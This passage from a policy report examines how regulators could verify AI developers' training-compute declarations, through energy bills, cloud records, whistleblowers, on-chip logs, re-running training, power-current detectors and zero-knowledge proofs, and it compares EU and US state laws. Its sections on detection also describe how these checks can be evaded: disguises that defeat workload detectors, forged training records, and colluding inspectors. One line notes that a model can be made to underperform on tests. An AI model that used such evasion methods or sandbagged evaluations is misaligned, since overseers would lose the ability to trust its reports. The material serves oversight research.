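Developers already have to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Suppose each chip in the example, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts. Over 60 days, 8,000 of them use about 13.8 gigawatt-hours. An authority that sees this amount on an electricity bill can divide it by 1.2 kilowatts to get about 11.5 million chip-hours. If the developer had declared the same chips but only 33 days of training, the bill would show almost twice the energy that the declaration implies.

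An energy reading is useful evidence when it comes from the electricity company or an independent data-centre operator. If the developer estimated the energy by multiplying its own chip-hours by 1.2 kilowatts, dividing that estimate by 1.2 kilowatts gives back the same chip-hours.

A meter also can't identify the job that used the electricity. A data centre may train one model while running others for customers, and the building's monthly bill covers all of it. More detailed readings help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that even tamper-detecting power meters can't reveal what the chips are computing.

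An auditor can't work out utilisation from the number of chip-hours alone. They would also need to know how efficiently the model should run on the cluster and how much power it should draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved research problems. Energy records are therefore better at exposing missing chips or missing weeks than at exposing a false utilisation figure.

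The Commission doesn't seem in a hurry to improve these records. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that the Commission gave energy reporting a lower priority for the year.

### What the cloud company knows

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps data on its computing jobs for billing and performance monitoring. If these records show that the developer in the example rented 8,000 connected chips for 60 days, the authority knows that the chips could have performed at most 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A declaration of 0.9 × 10^25 then implies a utilisation of about 22 per cent. This is possible, so the records don't prove that the declaration is false, but the developer now has a specific utilisation figure to justify.

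More detailed records could narrow the range. For example, data traffic between chips gives some indication of how heavily the chips were used. The cluster's layout also helps distinguish training from other jobs, because tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network suggest a large training run.

Some developers own their data centres, and others have close ties to the firms that supply them, so the cloud company's records are not always independent. Erben and colleagues warn that cloud records are less valuable in these cases. The records may also cover only part of a training run if the developer used several suppliers, and the authority would then have to combine data from all of them.

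Cloud companies may also refuse to hand over confidential information about their customers. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. Honest developers would have a reason to take part if the authority then asked them fewer questions. But a dishonest developer could decline, and the authority would learn little from that refusal if many honest developers declined too.

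The UN board describes a stronger version in which developers would notify a government or international body about a planned training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before giving them access to the chips.

### Inferring compute from performance

Anyone who can use a model can test it, so an authority doesn't need the developer's records to measure performance. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase. These errors help predict the model's scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from the scores to estimate the compute.

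If a model performs as well as others that used ten times its declared compute, the authority should investigate. But the developer may just have found a more efficient way to train. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which extra training on artificial examples raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the extra training used only about 2 per cent of the original compute. An authority that judged compute by performance alone would have greatly overestimated it.

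A wider range of tests makes this mistake less likely. Even then, the authority needs recent models for comparison, since training methods keep improving. Developers can also make a model underperform in tests.

A factor of 1.8, as in the example, is probably too small for this method to detect. Its most realistic use, which Erben and colleagues suggest, is to spot-check models that developers say are clearly below the threshold. It could also identify models whose training runs nobody declared.

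### People who know the real figure

An employee can provide evidence that no calculation can, such as a message showing that managers knew the real total and reported a lower one. Such evidence distinguishes deliberate misreporting from honest error. It can also expose a fraud in which all the submitted figures agree, or one in which the cloud company took part.

EU whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies, and leave open whether the existing protections are enough. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest checks to introduce, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the deception and how loyal those people are.

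Hundreds of engineers may know roughly how many chips a run used, but only a few people may know what the company told the authority. An engineer who never sees the declaration can't notice that it is false. Publishing the declared total, or at least showing it to the technical staff, would greatly increase the number of people able to contradict it. (Erben and colleagues don't propose this, and developers might object that competitors would learn from the figure.)

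Silence from employees is weak evidence that a declaration is accurate. A ship's captain exposed the extra oil on the *Essex*, but only after the ship had carried extra oil twice. An authority can schedule an audit, but it can't control when or whether a whistleblower comes forward.

### What belongs in the total

An auditor with perfect records can still disagree with an honest developer about which operations count. The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. When assessing whether a model is over the 10^25 threshold, a developer counts the cumulative compute used to train it. For a model that isn't in the systemic-risk category, the developer counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. A developer may therefore correctly give two totals for the same model.

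The following invented project shows how much the cumulative total depends on the rule. Its main run trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Compute figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Compute | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 9.0 | Count | Count |
| Writing private practice examples | 0.6 | Count | Leave out |
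| Model's attempts during reinforcement learning | 0.2 | Count | Count |
| Updating the model after those attempts | 0.3 | Count | Count |
| Training a separate model to grade the attempts | 0.4 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Abandoned experiments | 3.0 | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Total counted** | | **10.1** | **9.5** |

The project just exceeds the EU threshold under the Commission's rules but falls below it under the other proposal. If everything counted, the total would be 13.5.

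### Artificial examples and trial and error

The two rules differ on synthetic data, training material that an AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would normally leave it out, since a developer can reuse the data to train other models, just as it can reuse text written by people. They point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data or which model generated it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

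The Commission's exception for public data makes sense because other companies can't be expected to know how much compute went into text they found online. It also means two developers can generate identical data but report different totals because only one of them published it.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters so that it does better. The Commission's annex doesn't specify whether these attempts count toward training compute, but its general rule of including whatever contributes to a model's capabilities should cover them. Erben and colleagues would count attempts that depend on the model's current state, because such attempts are of little use for training a different model.

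A declared total can miss most of the compute if it leaves out part of the training process. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a total that left out the generation would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Language models have historically used most of their compute in the main training run, but for its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the total on later training to improve reasoning.

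The basic parameter formula also misses these attempts, because it counts only the tokens the model learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer has to add 2 × *P* operations for each generated token. The hardware method includes this work if it runs on the same chips as the training. If the attempts run on a separate cluster, the auditor has to know that the cluster exists.

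The Commission says that compute for training a separate grading model need not count, but its list of exclusions doesn't include the compute for running that model to score attempts. Under the general rule, this compute should probably count, though a developer could reasonably read the guidelines differently.

### Parent models and abandoned runs

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a more capable one, often called the parent. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent, so a model can fall far below the threshold even if it gets much of its ability from a parent far above it. The Commission still counts any compute the parent uses to generate private training data.

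The Commission excludes experiments that only teach the staff something. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, similarly excludes versions of a model that the developer discards, on the grounds that nothing from them goes directly into the final model. But engineers may have learned from a failed experiment how to do the final run with less compute, in which case the experiment's compute contributed to the result without being counted in the total.

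An auditor also has to decide whether a developer really discarded a run. If the developer later merges the run's parameters into the final model, the Commission requires it to count the run's compute. However, when a developer combines several trained models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the one that used the most compute. Ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute, and say that regulators may need to reconsider the rule if that happens.

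When a chip fails, engineers may have to repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. The Commission's annex doesn't specify whether to count the lost work, but the difference is too small to matter much. During Llama 3's training, hardware failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent. Engineers may also deliberately repeat calculations to save memory. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these repeats, though chip logs may include them.

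A total can be wrong because compute was mismeasured or misclassified, so an auditor should ask for it item by item. In the invented project, a developer who reported 9.5 might have applied a different rule to the practice examples or concealed them. If the records list the 0.6 and explain why the developer excluded it from the total, the dispute is about the rule. The auditor has more reason to suspect misreporting if the 0.6 is missing from the records. The Commission expects developers to document their methods, assumptions and uncertainties, which should make such exclusions easier to check.

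### Who settles a disagreement about the rules

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission will use the guidelines when it enforces the Act, but a developer who reads the Act differently may be honestly mistaken.

The Commission can amend the guidelines as technology changes, but there is no clear evidence that it has changed the counting rules since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. However, it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for identifying such models as the 2025 guidelines and mentions no new counting rule. The systemic-risk threshold may change sooner, since LexisNexis reports that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included reviewing the compute threshold.

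### Training that continues after release

A developer may keep training a model after releasing it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission treats a model as the same one from its first large pre-training run onwards, unless another company significantly modifies it. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10^24, the model has therefore crossed the threshold. An auditor who checks only the original run will miss this, so the developer needs to update the declared figure, and the auditor needs to recheck it, for as long as training continues.

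A company that modifies another company's model has to compare the compute it used for the modification with a third of the original model's training compute, which it may not know. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't be expected to know or estimate the figure for a systemic-risk model can instead use a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company knows that the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its limit is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as high.

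## Can technical proof replace trust in the verifier?

Much of the evidence for a declared compute figure comes from records that the developer can edit. Researchers are looking for ways to produce records that nobody can alter without detection. Most of their designs involve two parties, a developer and a verifier who distrusts it. If a hired verifier might collude with the developer, a technical proof helps only to the extent that the authority relying on the verification can check the proof without that verifier.

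### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues treat the accuracy of declared work and the completeness of the declarations as separate questions. To establish completeness, the verifier has to account for everything that the known data centres did and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

They propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all these questions in a different way:

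| Layer | Evidence | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Logs that the chips sign | Current features are probably hackable, and fixing them may mean replacing chips |
| Network recorders | Data passing between chips | Some could fit existing clusters, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with re-running declared work | Could fit existing clusters, but technical problems remain |
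| Whistleblowers | Staff who come forward | Close to ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple and familiar, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could probably get around the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. They did not estimate how many years that would take.

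### Logs inside the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using the chips themselves to record evidence of training. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause its work, copy the part of the AI model in its memory, and compute a hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The chip would store the hash where the developer can't overwrite it, and the developer would keep the copy. An inspector who later read the hash could demand the matching copy and the records of the training run that produced it.

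The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly trains on 8,000 of them for 60 days, passing the legal limit at the halfway point. Only copies from the last 30 days show a run over the limit. If each chip logs once every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 8,000 will have logged at least once in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability *q* = 0.08 × 0.95, or 7.6 per cent. The number of chips needed for a probability *P* of catching the run is:

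n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

For a 90 per cent chance, the inspector needs 30 chips. If the developer owned a million chips, the inspector would need about 300.

Shavit made a similar calculation for the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world probably has more than 10 million chips by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. The number of inspections would grow in proportion to the number of chips.

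An owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its defences but usually leaves visible damage, so inspectors have to examine the chips physically. Shavit's proposal was a design rather than a prototype, and its hardware remains the weak point. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's relevant security features. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such logs require monitoring software that can prove nobody has altered it, and that this software still doesn't exist.

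A separate processor beside the AI chip might be easier to secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which this processor would keep a running total of FLOP without double-counting and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case.

### Re-running part of the work

A hash shows that the developer hasn't changed a file since the chip logged it, but not that the training records are true. A verifier can test the records by repeating some of the training. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the verifier picks a few of those intervals at random. For each one, the verifier starts from the model saved at the beginning, trains it on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved model. Jia and colleagues devised this method in 2021 to settle who had trained a model, and Shavit adapted it to check compliance with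 rules.

Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has invented 5 per cent of them. Re-running 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one invented interval. If the full run cost $7 million, re-running those 60 would cost about $42,000.

The saved models also form a chain, which makes it harder to declare too little. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens but declares only 8.3 trillion, it can't just delete the other intervals, because the remaining ones would no longer connect. It could try to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate. But the chain doesn't capture all the compute that belongs in the total. If another model wrote private training examples, they appear in the records as ordinary text, and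 re-running the training won't reveal the compute used to write them.

This calculation assumes that an invented interval always fails the test. Researchers have since found ways to create false records that pass the original version. Shavit left a secure version as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in 2025.

Two honest runs of the same training differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept near matches. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which checks fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by re-running it, also allows a numerical tolerance. Exact repetition would leave less room for cheating. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's calculations exactly repeatable,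 apparently with little loss of speed.

Developers won't hand over their models and data for verification, so Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the developer guards the exits to limit what information leaves. The verifier might learn only whether the records passed the check.

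### Recording the network

Chips training a large model together exchange data constantly, so a recorder between them could show whether the traffic fits the declared run. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that standard tools can often capture traffic between servers, but capturing traffic between chips inside one server usually requires special hardware. Baker and colleagues write that nobody has a complete method for proving from such recordings that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

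Cankaya and colleagues would instead record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Their device sends the verifier only hashes, and the developer stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of total traffic.

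The developer and the verifier don't need to trust the same processor. Optical splitters give each a copy of the signals, so the developer can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the developer hasn't altered them.

The device is meant to stop the developer from getting a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, but it wouldn't detect the hidden training run directly. It depends on guards to make sure there is no other way out. Nobody has built it yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much, but they cite existing equipment that is fast enough.

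### Measuring power from outside

A sensor on the power supply doesn't depend on the chip's own software, but it can still miss hidden computation. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much a perfect power meter could miss. In the worst case, it could miss 116 per cent of everything the machine could do in its declared number format, a figure that can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. The upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

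The 8,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform at most 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. If the A100 percentages applied to them, a meter alone might miss 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the EU threshold. With all the restrictions, it could miss only 2.4 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. A power meter therefore seems much more useful alongside re-running than on its own.

Other researchers have tried to identify the type of work instead of its amount. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' built-in readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. But the operator controls the software that takes those readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore measured electrical current from outside. Both detectors did worse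 against some new disguises, one of which cut Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that is trained to recognize only the declared work and flags anything else, so it doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. In a test on a single Nvidia H200, a probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, answered requests or sat idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training between requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

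This is the most encouraging test so far, but its conditions were very different from those in a real cluster. The model had only 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector. The 8.8 hours also included less than half an hour of answering requests, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher. The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested their detector on artificial power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

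### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes commitments to its model and training data, which work like hashes and prevent later changes. It then computes a proof that, for example, a certain training step turned one committed version of the model into the next. The authority can check this proof itself, so a corrupt verifier couldn't sell a false report, as it could under any method that relies on an inspector.

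*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of proof: that a particular model produced an output, that each training step followed the declared procedure, and that the training had some general property. Proofs of each step are the most useful for verifying compute because the authority can count the steps. Proofs of a general property can require much less computation. For example, a developer can prove that its model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, so the proof doesn't show how much compute the training used.

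Proving every step requires a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proving training substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is longer, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up measurements of individual operations, made on one A100 with artificial data, and no complete training run was proved. The model in the earlier example has 180 billion parameters, almost 14 times as many as the largest model in those estimates.

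Even a complete proof would cover only the declared run, not whatever else the developer's chips were doing.

### Who installs the devices and keeps the keys

All these methods leave some jobs to people, such as installing the sensors. A verifier who attaches one to the wrong cable can make every later reading worthless. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one open design, take apart a random sample of devices, and put the rest in cases that show any tampering. These precautions protect a developer and a verifier from each other. If the two are colluding, the relying authority has to take part in the checks itself or send someone else.

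Someone also has to witness the recording of declared work that the detector learns from. Kimpson found that if the recording leaves out a type of declared work, the detector raises constant alarms, which everyone notices. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson compares this to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors who check warheads against a template first have to know that the template is genuine. A corrupt witness might have to lie only once, about the recording, rather than about every shipment as a corrupt cargo surveyor does.

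On-chip logging requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. The chip runs only software that the manufacturer has signed, so whoever holds the signing key could approve a version that doesn't log properly. Shavit recognises that a manufacturer and a developer might collude in this way. Google fills both roles, since it designs its own AI chips and trains its own models on them.

The choice of samples is easier to protect. Cankaya and colleagues use a "coin-flip protocol", in which each side commits to a secret number before either reveals it, and a formula combines the two. Neither side can control the result alone, but they can if they collude, so the authority should supply one of the numbers. Such a protocol could have stopped staff at Toamasina from rigging the lottery, but not from withholding declarations from it. A draw among registered chips has the same weakness if the register is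 incomplete.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change plans. Someone still has to ask for an explanation and judge whether to believe it.

False alarms give a colluding inspector an excuse to ignore real ones. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a cluster of 8,000 chips would produce about 22,000 a day, though this rate is only a rough guide because it is based on a single alarm. An authority could ignore isolated alarms and respond when thousands of chips raise them together, which a large hidden run should cause them to do. But the inspector who decides which groups of alarms matter could dismiss the real one as another malfunction.

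The authority can reduce this risk by keeping the raw recordings and having someone else review a sample of the dismissed alarms (a backcheck). Kimpson also recommends giving the detector known training work to check that it reacts. If the authority did this without telling the inspector, it would test the inspector too. The test training has to resemble what a cheat would run, because a damaged detector may still catch obvious cases.

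### Could this work within a few years?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that a few years of serious effort would be enough. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, and the network recorder would use mostly existing parts. Sensors went from proposals to successful tests on real chips within about a year. The field had received little money when Baker and colleagues wrote, and they mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main hardware proposals.

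However, little of this has been tested. The successful detector ran on one chip, and the network recorder and secure on-chip logs don't yet exist. Security hardware also tends to need several rounds of attack and repair before anyone should rely on it, and a determined government would attack it harder than academic testers have. A few years may be enough to develop useful checks on a cooperative developer's declared runs, but that timeline looks optimistic for a system that could catch a government hiding a run.

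Hidden data centres are the hardest part, because a data centre that nobody knows about contains no recorders or sensors. Shavit proposes registering chips as they leave the factory, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such advanced chips in 2023. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to trace some of them. The 8,000 chips in the example amount to only 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's estimated shipments for 2023. Satellite images and suppliers' records may help to find missing chips, but Baker and colleagues treat these only as supplements. Until a reliable register exists, finding hidden data centres will depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

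## Who checks compute declarations today?

Until technical proofs work on real clusters, checking a declared compute figure requires access to the developer's records. The European Commission has a legal right to ask for them. Three American states use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but don't require developers to report it. The table shows the situation in early October 2026.

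| Arrangement | Is training compute declared? | Does an outside party check the figure? | Who appoints that party? | Who pays? | What may it see? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the Commission decides to | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Documents, the model, its source code |
| California SB 53, on transparency | No | No | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, on transparency | No | No | – | – | – |
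| Illinois SB 315, on transparency and audits | No | Not expressly; a yearly audit covers safety practices | The developer | The developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, with limits on copying |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, on auditors | No | No; optional audits cover compliance with state law | The developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the two sides agree |
| White House Accord | No | No; an outside auditor covers safety controls | Each company | Not specified | Not specified |

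None of these arrangements requires an independent check of the compute figure. The outside audits that governments and companies agreed on in 2026 cover safety practices, such as how a developer assesses a model's dangers and protects it from theft.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU AI Act, a developer may have to disclose its training compute in two ways. Article 53 requires technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. If the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 also requires the developer to notify the Commission and provide the information needed to show that the model reached it. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model another way, it can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

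Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the chip-hours, utilisation logs and token counts behind a total. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines under Article 101. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

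The Commission can impose the fine for negligence as well as intent, so it only has to prove that the developer was careless in calculating its training compute, not that anyone knew the true total.

If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, who must be independent of AI developers. Presumably the Commission pays these experts, since they act on its behalf, but the article has no rule on who pays. The experts can access the model through the developer's API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or through other technical means, including source code.

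These powers suit safety testing better than checking compute, because much of the evidence about compute is in the training records rather than the finished model. Article 92 doesn't mention visits to data centres, so the Commission would depend mostly on what the developer sends under Article 91, and could fine the developer if the records turned out to be wrong.

Erben and colleagues list verification among the parts of the Act that may need clarification. The Commission made its first formal requests in August, but they concerned other subjects. There is no public sign yet that it has tested a compute figure.

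### American laws with a threshold but no declaration

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). To reach 10^26 operations in 60 days at the utilisation in the earlier example, a developer would need about 49,000 chips instead of 8,000. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

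The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires transparency reports to include details such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, but not its training compute.

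In these states, a developer in effect declares its compute by treating a model as covered or not covered. Suppose a run took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the developer recorded only 0.95 × 10^26. If it has no other large models, the developer files nothing, and the state's lawyers have no false declaration to use against it. In the EU, the same developer would have to state the false total in writing.

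The Illinois act counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. But it has no detailed counting rules like the Commission's, so the developer can also argue about what counts.

The law firms disagree about New York's law. Levi and colleagues report that it also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois thresholds as closely following New York's amended act. Levi and colleagues may be describing the law before it was amended. A cost test would matter for verification because a developer could avoid the law by understating what it paid for the chips.

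Illinois may be able to obtain a compute figure without passing another law. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the Agency", meaning the state's emergency management agency. The act then lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could argue that the agency can't ask for anything else. If the agency asked for training compute and any such challenge failed, Illinois would have a written figure to check.

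The penalty for a false figure on that form would be small compared with the cost of training. The act allows $1,000 for each day a developer fails to correct false information, or $365,000 a year. At the conversion rate used earlier for a run of 10^25 FLOP, a run at the American threshold costs roughly $70 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for specific offences, such as making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to have an audit. A wrong compute figure might not fall under any of them.

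### The annual audit in Illinois

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. California and New York impose no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules.

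Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. These rules prohibit a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Gujarat's factories could do the same under the old rules, although Gujarat limited how many years in a row an auditor could keep a client. The Illinois act has no such limit, no random assignment and no second audit to check the first.

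The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the act sets penalties only for developers, not for an auditor who signs a false report. If the state could prove that an auditor had lied, it might use other laws, such as those on fraud.

An auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict taking notes, making copies or removing anything. These limits may be workable for reading a policy document, but they would make checking compute difficult, because the auditor would have to run calculations on 60 days of logs from 49,000 chips, probably on a computer that the developer supplies. If the auditor can't keep copies, anyone who wants to recheck the work later will have to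 ask the developer for the same records.

The state sees less than the auditor, because the developer sends the agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the report. The developer may black out trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the type of redaction and the reason for it. Training compute is an obvious candidate for redaction. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general sues.

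### Why a safety audit can miss a false compute figure

An auditor who checks safety practices might ask whether the developer tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, who approved the release, and how the developer protects the model from theft. The answers could all be satisfactory even if the developer had reported only half its real compute. Someone checking the compute would need different records and skills to find out how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation, and what work the developer left out of the total.

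An Illinois auditor may have to decide which models the law covers. Suppose a developer admits that one model is over the compute threshold but declares another just under it, at 0.95 × 10^26 operations. The auditor could argue that the second model's compute records are reasonably necessary to the audit, because without them the auditor can't tell whether the developer should have published a transparency report. The developer could reply that the audit covers only models over the threshold. The first audits are more than a year away, so no court has had to rule on this.

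A company that claims to have trained nothing above 10^26 operations is, by its own account, not a frontier developer and doesn't have to hire an auditor. If the claim is false, the company would avoid hiring the person best placed to find out. This is mainly a problem with companies approaching the threshold for the first time, since a company with several models well above it will have an auditor anyway.

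### California registers auditors but doesn't require audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law requires any developer to have an audit, and SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

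SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. These organisations can accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They also can't depend on the company for their operations or management. When the state writes its procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, it must consider conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

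A developer may still want an audit, because SB 813 makes it relevant evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model. The judge or jury can decide how much weight to give it. But developers don't necessarily have a reason to hire a strict auditor, since a critical report could help the plaintiff.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help anyone who wanted to check their work later.

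The bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as it went through the legislature. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. A future job is a form of side payment, and it is hard to prove if nobody discusses it before then.

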